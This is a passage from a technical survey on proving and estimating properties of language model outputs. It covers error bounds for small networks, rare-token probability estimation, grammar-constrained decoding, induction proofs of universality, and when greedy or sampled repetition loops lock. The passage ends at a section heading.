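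On 100 trained networks, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them, but for about half it proved nothing, even though brute force showed that the networks were essentially always right. Many of the networks it failed on deviate from the proposed algorithm. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave an accuracy bound of zero for all 100. Wu and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the earlier explanation is wrong, because they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

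Neither of these case studies involves a transformer with a feed-forward part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one that adds two numbers modulo 59. It has one layer, vectors with 128 entries and 512 neurons, with the attention weights fixed at 1/2. They found that the feed-forward part approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

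over φ from −π to π, for a few values of k. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in a numerical approximation of the integral: it evaluates the curve at one value of φ, and its weights set the rectangle's width.

This gives an error bound without running the network on all 3,481 inputs. Once a linear part of the ReLU is set aside, the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so the height at any point of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's φ. The sum of these bounds depends only on how the neurons' values of φ are spaced and weighted, not on a, b or c. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

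For the main model, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the integral explains something, but this bound is 11 to 16 times the true error. The bound also applies to an error inside the network, not to the accuracy, so it doesn't yet prove which token has the highest logit. Of 151 models trained from different seeds, 100 had the same basic structure in all their neurons.

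Verifiers can also check an explanation directly. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour, and most methods for finding circuits test them on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a small change to the input can stop a circuit from matching the behaviour it is meant to explain. It uses neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous regions of inputs. Such a guarantee relates the circuit to the full network, so both can still give the wrong answer. The method relies on verifiers, so it is likely to work only where their bounds stay tight.

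### Estimating the probability of a rare token

A proof that a model is right on 95% of inputs doesn't help much against rare failures. To prove that a harmful token appears on at most one input in a billion, worst-case bounds would have to succeed on almost every input. The Alignment Research Center funded the work on Max-of-K and published a response alongside it, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. In it, the center calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and proposes heuristic explanations instead.

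The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we assume that the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. For the 1,024 remainders above, this assumption gives a typical sum of 0.32 instead of the worst case of 10.24. The result is only an estimate, and it may have to change when someone finds a correlation.

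In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the probability that a particular token t has the highest logit, and is therefore the greedy output, when the prompt is drawn from a given distribution. They used three small language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers, each with vectors of 512 entries and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew prompts from eight distributions in which the tokens at different positions are independent. One of these distributions produces random fragments of Python code ending in a colon.

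For each model and distribution, running about 4.3 billion prompts gave the true token probabilities, and the test used 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would probably miss any given one of these tokens.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare token more likely and then corrects for the change by weighting the samples. Suppose the model outputs t exactly when two positions each hold a particular token, and each does so independently with probability 1/10,000, so the event has probability 10^-8. If the method raises both probabilities to 1/10, about 1 in 100 samples triggers the event. Each of these samples gets weight (0.0001/0.1)² = 10^-6, so the average is again 10^-8. One version adjusts the probabilities at each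 position separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the logit of t. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can also find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods estimate how often the model outputs t without searching for such prompts. One records the final vector h for each of n prompts and splits it into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder. Assuming the two parts are independent, it combines every component with every remainder and counts how many of the n² artificial vectors give t the highest logit. With 65,536 real vectors, this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the difference between t's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the difference reaches zero.

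Importance sampling gave the best estimates, with the position-by-position version more accurate on smaller models and the random walk more accurate on larger ones. Recombining vectors came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for prompts, because finding a prompt that leads to a given output can be infeasible even when estimating the output's probability is easy. This would happen if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input.

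### What an estimate guarantees

If the correction is exact, an importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. Since it is also never negative, it can exceed 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. An estimate of 10^-7 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10^-9. Any estimate above zero also comes with a prompt that triggers the token, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it.

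An estimate of zero does not prove that no triggering prompt exists, which is the guarantee that matters for safety. The estimate is zero whenever the search finds no such prompt, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest tokens. Recombining vectors avoids zeros, but its error is unknown because the component and the remainder are uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent. In practice, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

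Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of 10^-8, for example, could be the product of eight conditional probabilities of 1/10, each of which is easy to estimate. The ideal form of the method is unbiased, but their version samples final vectors from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on how good the fit is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat recombination on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied on the 2-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because of its upward bias.

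Like any statistical estimate, these probabilities also depend on the chosen distribution of prompts, and they offer little protection against a user who searches for a bad prompt.

### Estimates without running the model

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes a more specific research goal, which is to predict a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does for the same amount of computation. This goal relies on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that a method that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate anything that sampling can, at least as well.

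*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) does this for some feed-forward networks with random weights, using only the weights, without running the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the Alignment Research Center sometimes estimated the probability of events to within 30% of the true value, even when the events were 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation.

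Trained networks are much harder because training creates correlations that an independence assumption misses. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, the Alignment Research Center writes that doing as well as sampling on a model with just 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. According to its research overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the programme also needs a way to handle real prompts, whose distribution nobody can write down as a formula.

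Wu and Hilton's experiments also stop after one token. They note that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the behaviours people fear involve long generated texts.

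## Token-by-token proofs about generated text

A generated text can have thousands of tokens, and a proof that handles each forward pass separately grows with the text. Induction keeps the proof the same size at every length. It starts from a property of the text so far, called an invariant, and has to establish two facts:

1. Every prompt in the specification has the property.
2. If an unfinished text has the property, the text still has it after greedy decoding adds one token.

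The property then holds after every step. The second fact concerns a single forward pass, but it has to hold for every text, of any length, that satisfies the invariant.

The proof that a model never outputs a token v whose row is a weighted average of other rows uses the invariant "greedy decoding has not added v so far". Every step preserves this invariant because v never has the highest logit, whatever the vector h is. Most useful invariants are not preserved for every h, so either the decoder has to enforce them or the network has to maintain them.

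### Masks that enforce a grammar

A decoder can enforce an invariant with a mask, which sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity before each argmax. Greedy decoding then picks the remaining token with the highest logit. The invariant usually comes from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Developers use grammars to make models write text that other programs can read, such as database queries.

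*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the prefix language of a grammar as the set of all beginnings of valid texts. The mask allows a token only if the output stays in the prefix language, and allows the end-of-text token only if the output is already valid.

Suppose a valid text is a sum of digits, such as 7 or 3+5+1. The vocabulary contains the ten digits, the plus sign, the end-of-text token and many ordinary words. The mask needs only two rules:

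- If the output is empty or ends in a plus sign, allow any digit.
- If the output ends in a digit, allow the plus sign and the end-of-text token.

The invariant is that some valid text begins with the output so far. It holds for the empty output. An output that ends in a plus sign becomes valid with one more digit, and an output that ends in a digit is already valid. So every step preserves the invariant, and the mask always allows at least one token. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it also applies to an untrained network. Rounding errors can't invalidate it either, because minus infinity is below every finite logit.

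Now suppose the prompt asks for two digits that add up to 7, and the model computes these logits:

| Output so far | Highest logits | Tokens allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | "Sure" 6.0, "3" 4.5, "4" 4.1 | digits | 3 |
| 3 | "and" 5.2, "+" 3.9, end 1.0 | "+", end | + |
| 3+ | "5" 4.4, "4" 4.3 | digits | 5 |
| 3+5 | "+" 3.0, end 2.9 | "+", end | + |

The mask removes "Sure" and "and", but it doesn't rule out 3+5 when that is the wrong sum. It also doesn't make the model stop. If the plus sign scores higher than the end-of-text token after every digit, the text grows forever, and every prefix still satisfies the invariant. The mask therefore guarantees a syntactically valid sum only if the model ends the text.

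A length cap alone does not fix this, because it may cut the text off at "3+5+". But if the mask also counts tokens and forbids the plus sign whenever fewer than three remain (the number needed for a plus sign, a digit and the end-of-text token), every output is valid and ends within the cap.

### When a mask leaves nothing to choose

In a real vocabulary, tokens may not line up with the grammar's symbols. A single token can contain a plus sign and a digit, or half of a keyword. To compute the mask, the decoder therefore has to work out how each token fits the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) does this in advance for the whole vocabulary. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that accuracy can drop significantly when a decoder handles the mismatch between tokens and symbols badly.

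The proof also needs at least one allowed token at every step, and adding a second filter can leave none. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) show this with GPT-2 in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*. They kept only the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step and then required a number that starts with "0." and continues in digits. After "0.7", none of the 200 tokens was a digit or the end-of-text token, so generation could not continue. Sampling at temperature 1 reached such a dead end with probability 0.434. Greedy decoding always wrote "0.5", which is not a dead end, but the mask did not guarantee this.

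They fix this by going back one token, permanently forbidding the token that led to the dead end, and continuing from there. This keeps every text the model could have finished, but it changes the probabilities.

For some properties, no fast mask is likely to exist. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies checks that decide whether a partial text can still become valid. With a perfect check, a decoder needs at most one call per vocabulary token at each position. But the check itself can be hard to compute. Suppose a text consists of D bits, each determining whether a particular weight is included, and the text is valid if the included weights add up to a given total. A finished text can be checked by addition, but deciding whether the first few bits can still lead to the total is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. For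 ordinary grammars, parsers can quickly decide whether a partial text can still become valid, so masks are practical for syntax but generally not for properties such as "the program passes all its tests".

Botta and colleagues also show how many model calls a good check saves. If the only valid text is a string of D zeros and the model writes random bits, generating whole texts until one is valid takes D · 2^D calls on average, while checking each token as it is generated takes 2D. For 30 bits, checking each token reduces the average from about 32 billion calls to 60.

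### How a mask can force improbable text

If the greedy output is valid without a mask, adding the mask doesn't change it. Every prefix of a valid text is in the prefix language, so the mask allows each token that greedy decoding chose. That token still has the highest logit after the mask removes others.

The mask changes the output when the unmasked output would be invalid, and the result can be a text to which the model assigns a tiny probability. Park and colleagues use a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-bit string that starts with 1. They asked the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of its samples ended in 1 without a mask, but only 30% did with the mask.

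The distortion arises at the first token, where the model gives 0 and 1 roughly equal probability and the mask allows both because each can begin a valid string. After a 0, the only valid string left is 00000. In the paper's illustration, the model gives this string a probability of 0.45^5 × 10^-8, or about 2 × 10^-10. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) computes the same distortion for a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability, for which masked sampling produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

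Under greedy decoding, the masked output is always 00000 if the logit of 0 exceeds that of 1 by any amount. If the logit of 1 is higher, the mask does no harm at that step.

To sample valid texts in the model's own proportions, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by a second factor:

weight(v) = P(v | text so far) · c(text so far, then v)

Here c is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid text. A mask in effect replaces every nonzero c with 1. In the example, the true c is about 4 × 10^-10 after a 0 and far larger after a 1, so greedy decoding on these weights starts with 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that, for this reason, a class of fast masked decoders samples from the distorted distribution.

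Computing c exactly is intractable in general, since it depends on the network's output on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues approximate it from above. Their algorithm starts with the mask's value of 1 and lowers the estimate after each sample, as it measures how much probability belongs to invalid continuations. The estimates converge to the true values if the model's texts almost always end, but this can take many samples for a single prompt.

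Another approach is to change the weights so that the model's own text fits the grammar better. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 9.8 points for masked greedy decoding across three tasks and three model sizes.

The distortion is worse if the mask also forbids tokens that could lead to valid texts. Such a mask is sound but incomplete, in the terms used for verifiers. The guarantee still holds, but the decoder may now alter text that would have been valid without the mask. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measures this distortion for TypeScript, a typed programming language. The mask it tests checks types as well as syntax, but rejects some legal constructions, including calls to functions that the program defines later. When the model's most likely continuation is such a call,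 the mask forces the model to write unusual code, which often runs on until it reaches a limit.

At temperature 0.1, the lowest in this experiment, the mask reduced the share of programs from Qwen-2.5-32B that passed all tests from 82.3% to 72.3%. It also reduced the share that compiled, from 98.1% to 90.9%, although it is meant to make programs compile. Across all models, only 0.69% of the masked programs were invalid for reasons other than hitting a limit, so the invariant mostly held and the problem was termination. In a separate experiment, complete masks for syntax alone improved test results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

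### What restrictive grammars take away

If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the model has to answer without writing down any intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this restricts an idealised transformer to problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work had shown that a fixed-depth circuit can compute one forward pass of such a transformer. A finite set of possible outputs has a longest member, so the number of forward passes has a fixed maximum. Stacking the circuits for these passes gives another circuit of fixed depth.

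Circuits of this kind probably can't decide whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another. If they could, two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different, TC0 and NL, would be equal. The same kind of transformer can solve the problem if it may write enough intermediate steps first. Banerjee and colleagues therefore prove a second result: with a grammar that accepts reasoning steps followed by an answer in the original format, suitable transformers can carry out any Turing machine's computation one step per token. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.)

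The limit concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a real model loses on a short problem. It also covers only grammars with finitely many valid texts. Banerjee and colleagues leave open the case of grammars with infinitely many.

Their decoder, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening delimiter, then applies the mask until the closing one. They tested it under greedy decoding on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems whose answers are formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models.

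| Model | No mask, no reasoning | Mask throughout | No mask, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns are close for nearly all nine models, so the mask itself did little harm. The masked models lacked room to reason. Results on FOLIO, a logic benchmark, support this. The grammar used for FOLIO allows reasoning in comments, and all three models tested did better with masking from the start than with unmasked reasoning.

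CRANE weakens the guarantee, however. On GSM-Symbolic, 88% to 100% of its formulas were valid, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when the mask was applied throughout. CRANE applies the mask only after a delimiter, so the mask has no effect if the model never generates one. In both settings, the 600-token limit can cut a formula short.

### Why argmax stops small errors from building up

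Without a mask, the proof has to show that the network itself produces a suitable token at every step. Argmax helps because, as with rounding errors, a margin of more than twice the largest error in any logit keeps the token the same. The next forward pass then takes this exact token as input instead of the slightly wrong logits.

By contrast, if a system fed its numerical output back into itself and each step enlarged the error by 1%, the error would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Servers do store the keys and values of earlier positions between steps, and these contain rounding errors. But each stored number is computed from exact tokens through at most one stack of layers, so its error doesn't pass through a longer chain of computations as the text grows.

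If a model samples the right token with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the whole text is right with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With the same probabilities, greedy decoding gets the whole text right every time, because a token with probability 0.999 always has the highest logit. This would be true even if the right token had a probability of only 0.4 at each step, as long as every other token had a lower probability.

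If a wrong token has the highest probability at even one step, greedy decoding produces wrong text every time, so an induction proof has to cover every step.

### A worked example: running parity

Suppose a prompt consists of n bits followed by a colon. The model has to write one letter per bit, E if the number of ones up to and including that bit is even and O if it is odd. For the bits 1011, the right output is O, O, E, O, and the last letter gives the parity of the whole string.

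The invariant is that all letters so far are right. To preserve it, the model needs only the last letter it wrote (or the colon, which counts as E) and the next bit. If the bit is 0, it repeats the letter, and if the bit is 1, it switches to the other letter. There are only four cases, however long the prompt is.

The last letter is easy to read because it is at the current position. An attention head has to fetch the bit from n positions back. Suppose the head gives the right position a score of 10 and every other position a score of 0, whatever the length. Let its value be +1 for a one, −1 for a zero, and 0 for the colon and the letters. The right position then gets e^10, or about 22,026, times as much weight as any other, but the number of other positions keeps growing:

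| Positions in the context | Weight on the right bit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 |
| 100,000 | 0.180 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 |

Suppose the margin certificate shows, in each of the four cases, that the later layers choose the right letter whenever the head's output has the right sign and is at least 1/2 in size. In the worst case, all the other n − 1 bits are the opposite of the right one, and the context has 2n positions. The output's size is then at least

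(e^10 − (n − 1)) / (e^10 + 2n − 1)

This is at least 1/2 when 4n − 3 ≤ e^10, which means n ≤ 5,507. So the induction succeeds for every prompt of up to 5,507 bits. There are more than 10^1657 such prompts, and the proof consists of four margin certificates and one inequality.

The argument doesn't hold for longer prompts, and at some length the model itself starts to make mistakes. If the prompt is a one followed by 30,000 zeros, the head's output at the first step is about −0.15, which has the sign for a zero when it should have the sign for a one. On a random prompt of the same length, the contributions of the other bits would largely cancel out, and the sign would almost certainly be right. Tests on random prompts could therefore miss the failure.

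A proof for all lengths would need a score of at least ln(4n − 3), which rises by about 0.7 each time the prompt doubles in length. But in a standard trained network, layer normalisation and fixed weights limit how high the scores can go. Hard attention avoids this problem because it gives the other positions no weight, which is one reason theorists often assume it. The network must also find the right position at every length, which this example assumed.

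### When prompts in the set lead to different tokens

In the parity example, different prompts need different letters at the same step, so no single token leads for the whole set. A proof has to branch in such cases. Suppose a verifier has computed these bounds on the logits over a set of prompts:

| Token | Lowest possible logit | Highest possible logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.6 |
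| C | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Token C can't be chosen, because its logit never exceeds 1.1 and A's is never below 2.0. The next token could be either A or B. The verifier makes one branch for the prompts on which A may have the highest logit and another for those on which B may, appends the corresponding token to each, and continues each branch separately. If it can't determine which branch some prompts belong in, it must put those prompts in both. The proof remains sound, but it may then cover texts that the model never generates.

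A branch may exist only because the bounds are loose. Tighter bounds can remove it, as can splitting the set of prompts and computing bounds for each part. If two tokens remain possible at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion branches, so a verifier can't follow every branch for long.

An invariant can keep the number of branches small by letting the verifier merge them. After k steps, the parity prompts have led to 2^k different outputs, but the next step depends only on the last letter and the next bit, so four cases cover all of them. Similarly, branches that start with "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" can merge if the proof only has to show that the answer names Paris. The main difficulty is finding an invariant that is weak enough to merge branches but strong enough that it provably still holds after the next step. Nobody has a general method for doing this for a trained model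 on ordinary text.

### A trained model as a universal computer

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) gives the fullest example of such an induction on a trained model. It proves that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given as part of its input. The proof avoids both a growing context and an unmanageable number of cases.

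"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates a known universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. A Lag system stores its memory as a string of symbols. Each step reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, appends the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "ab gives c", for example, the string abd becomes bdc. The resulting Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, of which 2,011 append one symbol and 16 append two.

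At every step of the decoding loop, the model receives a fixed system prompt that lists all the rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. It writes one or two symbols and then stops. The loop appends them to the end of the string and moves its window forward by one symbol. Under ordinary decoding, by contrast, the model would read the whole text and write directly after the part it had just read.

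Both changes are necessary for the result. Moving the window lets a model with a fixed context work through a string of any length. Writing two symbols lets the string grow, since otherwise each step would delete one symbol and add one. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a system whose string can't grow is not universal.

The proof is then a short induction. If the string matches the Lag system's memory before a step, and the model correctly applies the rule for the two symbols it is given, the string still matches after the step. Each input contains only the system prompt and two symbols, so there are only 2,027 inputs to check. Schuurmans and colleagues found a system prompt for which the model gave the right output on all of them, running at temperature zero with fixed random seeds. Unlike the parity example, this proof doesn't need a bound on attention, because the context doesn't get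 longer.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model must always give the same answer to the same input. Fixed seeds don't ensure this on a shared server, where the size of the batch can change the logits. The check compared outputs, so it doesn't show how large the margins were or which rules a rounding difference could break.
- The string needs unlimited storage outside the model, and a program has to move the window.
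- Someone has to translate the program and its input into the machine's symbols first.
- Calling the result a "general purpose computer" relies on the Church-Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure.

The simulation is also extremely slow. Each rule replaces the first symbol of a pair after reading the second, so information moves easily to the left along the simulated tape but has to go all the way round the string to move right. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the machine's head one place left takes 200 steps and moving it one place right takes 980,400, and every step requires a separate call to the language model.

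It is debatable how much this shows about the language model. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that the same loop is universal with a 4-gram model, which looks up short sequences of tokens in a table. The universality therefore comes largely from the loop and the rules. The check establishes that Gemini could look up all 2,027 rules without a mistake.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the machine to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols; 14 of the rules append two symbols. They first verified the result on a later Gemini model, but Google withdrew it, so outsiders could not repeat the check. They therefore proved the result again for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public. An automated search found the system prompt by trying versions and feeding back which rules the model got wrong. With open weights,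 a checker can also fix the hardware and the order of operations, which removes much of the doubt about repeatability.

They then showed that the model itself needs no training. They froze networks with random weights and trained two small helper networks, one to turn each symbol into an input vector and one to turn the output back into a symbol. The helpers handle one symbol at a time, so the random network still has to combine the symbols. The method replaces argmax with rounding each output to the nearest vector in a fixed list. For each of three architectures, including attention and recurrent networks, all 30 random starting points led to a network that followed all 1,857 rules when the vectors had 64 entries.

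Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models' published failures at planning or logic come from not finding the right prompt, not from inherent limits on what the models can compute. The proof supports this only for the modified loop with an unlimited external string. It also doesn't show that anyone can find the prompt for a given task, or that the computation would finish in a reasonable time.

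The induction shows that every step follows the rules, but the model may never stop. If the simulated program runs forever, so does the model, and because the machine is universal, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the model will stop.

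## Proving that greedy output stops or repeats forever

A greedy decoder that reads only the last W tokens of its text must eventually stop or repeat itself, unlike a loop with unlimited storage.

### Why a fixed window forces repetition

Suppose a program repeatedly gives the model a window of the last W tokens and appends the token with the highest logit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^W different windows, so if the text never stops, some window must occur twice. Greedy decoding always picks the same token after the same window, so the same tokens follow both occurrences, and the text repeats forever.

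The argument also bounds how many tokens the model can generate before its output stops or starts repeating. For GPT-2, with V = 50,257 and W = 1,024, there are about 10^4814 possible windows. A computer that had generated a billion billion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^36, so nobody can decide whether a text ends by running the model until the bound guarantees a repeat. A better bound has to use the weights, because some rules that choose each token from the previous W, those that generate de Bruijn sequences, go through every possible window before repeating any.

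Short loops are much easier to prove, and anyone can check them from the text alone. Suppose GPT-2 repeats a 20-token sentence. After 1,044 tokens of exact repetition, the current window is identical to the window 20 tokens earlier, so the loop can never end.

The proof assumes that identical windows always give identical logits. Rounding differences on a shared server can break this assumption, and so can reusing stored keys and values. If the program doesn't recompute the keys and values for tokens still in the window, they depend on tokens that have already left it. In a model with k layers, the next token can then depend on the last k(W − 1) + 1 tokens, so the number of states is far larger, though still finite.

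Many systems stop when the window is full instead of sliding it. For these systems, it is more useful to prove that the model outputs the end-of-text token before reaching the limit. A model that reads its whole text, however long, might never repeat itself, since it could count 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. With a sliding window, the model must miscount by the time the numbers no longer fit in the window.

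### Models that stop under sampling but not under greedy decoding

Suppose a model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at every step and gives the token A the remaining 0.999. Sampled texts end after 1,000 tokens on average, but greedy decoding writes A forever.

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a model consistent if its sampled texts end with probability one, and proves that a model is consistent if its final vector h has bounded length, which layer normalisation ensures. The logits are then bounded too, so the end-of-text token has probability at least ξ at every step, for some fixed ξ > 0. The probability that a sample is still running after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)^t, which tends to zero as t grows.

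They then construct a consistent model that never stops under any decoding rule that always excludes the least probable token, as greedy decoding does. Their model is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, with weights chosen so that the end-of-text token always has a negative logit and every other token has a positive one. The same idea works for a transformer with bounded h. If the end-of-text token's constant b is low enough, that token is the least probable for every h, although its probability never reaches zero.

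The theorem shows only that such models exist. To test whether trained models behave this way, Welleck and colleagues counted how often recurrent models generated texts far longer than any in their training data. Their results suggest that endless texts occur in practice but don't prove it, because a very long text could still end eventually.

For sampling, their repair is to keep the end-of-text token among the candidates at every step. For greedy decoding, they change how the model computes that token's probability:

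p_end(t) = 1 − σ_0 · σ_1 · … · σ_t

The network computes each factor σ, but the formula caps it at 1 − ε. The product therefore keeps shrinking, and once it falls below 1/2, the end-of-text token is more probable than all the others together. With ε = 0.001, greedy decoding must stop by step 693. Like a mask that enforces syntax, this guarantee holds for any weights. It also limits length, because the text must end by that step even if it is incomplete.

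### When a loop locks

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, start from a text that already repeats itself and ask whether the model can still leave the loop. As long as it stays in the loop, every future context is known in advance. Each decoding rule therefore gives a fixed probability of continuing at each token. Let Q_n be the product of these probabilities over repetition n. After k copies, the probability of at least m more is

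Q_k · Q_(k+1) · … · Q_(k+m−1)

One forward pass over the repeated text gives all the logits needed to compute this. If each token in a repeated 20-token sentence has probability 0.9999, then Q is 0.998, and the loop continues for 100 more repetitions with probability 0.82.

A position is locked if the probability of continuing there is exactly one. Let q be the model's probability for the token that continues the loop, and r its probability for the most probable other token.

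- Greedy decoding locks the position if q > r.
- Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold π. If π is above 1/2, it locks the position exactly when q ≥ π.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least β times the highest. It locks the position exactly when r < βq.

| q | r | Greedy | Top-p, π = 0.9 | Min-p, β = 0.1 | Pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
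| 0.40 | 0.30 | locked | open | open | open |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | locked | open | locked | open |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | locked | locked | open | open |

Pure sampling, which keeps every token, never locks because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly one. This alone doesn't guarantee that a loop ends. If the chance of leaving were 1/n² at repetition n, a loop that had reached its second repetition would last forever with probability 1/2. Bounded logits rule this out by keeping the chance of leaving above some fixed positive number, though that number can be tiny. Chen and Wang measured chances of leaving at a single token as low as about 2 × 10^-13.

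### Why a bounded penalty can fail

Many programs try to break loops with a penalty that lowers the logits of tokens already used. If the penalty never exceeds D, greedy decoding stays locked wherever the margin is above D. Under top-p with π = 0.9, penalties of up to 1, 2 and 3 raise the value of q that guarantees a lock to only 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945, respectively.

A frequency penalty grows with every use of a token, but many programs count only recent uses, which bounds the penalty. For example, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default. The penalty in DRY, another common method, is also bounded in some loops. It grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but the passage can't extend across a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. For a loop with at most g tokens between such breaks, the default settings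 limit the penalty to 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. In Chen and Wang's tests, 61% of the locked loops with g = 6 stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with g = 8. Structured output such as JSON and dialogue has many of these breaks, so it is especially vulnerable to such loops.

A frequency penalty over the whole text can guarantee that greedy decoding stops. Suppose every logit lies between −30 and 30 before the penalty, as in the Gemma 2 models, and each use of a token lowers its logit by 0.5. After 121 uses, the token's logit is below −30, while the unused end-of-text token's logit is still at least −30. Greedy decoding can therefore choose each token at most 121 times, so with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it must stop within about 6.1 million tokens. But the penalty would spoil the text long before then, because it also applies to words like "the". On structured tasks,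 a penalty of only 0.1 per use reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

### Theorems and measurements about locked loops

Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 150 text units, mostly English and Chinese sentences with some dialogue, list items and code, each repeated up to 200 times. They counted a unit as locked if every position in the last ten repetitions was locked.

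| Decoding rule | Share of units locked |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% on all models |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71% to 100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens | 15% to 99% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty over the whole text | 0% on all models |

The row for top-p 0.9 alone shows 71% to 100% locked. This is also a minimum for greedy decoding, because a token with a probability of at least 0.9 always has the highest logit.

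The lock criteria and the survival product are theorems. A theorem also guarantees that a loop lasts forever, but only if the criterion holds at every position of every later repetition. The experiment establishes this for only ten repetitions, so its percentages don't prove that any loop is endless. For most models, the preference for continuing was still rising slowly after 200 repetitions, which makes a late escape seem unlikely. By then, the typical margin was at least 6 on every model, so rounding errors would rarely break the loop either.

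The experiment also doesn't measure how often models start to loop, because the repeated text was given to them. When the models wrote freely with their recommended sampling settings, loops appeared in 21% of structured outputs and 0% of prose outputs for Qwen3-4B, and in 16% and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In practice, a loop can run to the length limit without locking. At temperature 0.6 with no tokens excluded, no loop locks, yet 53 of 360 structured texts from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. With the recommended settings, which allow locks, 59 did.

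### Why reasoning models loop

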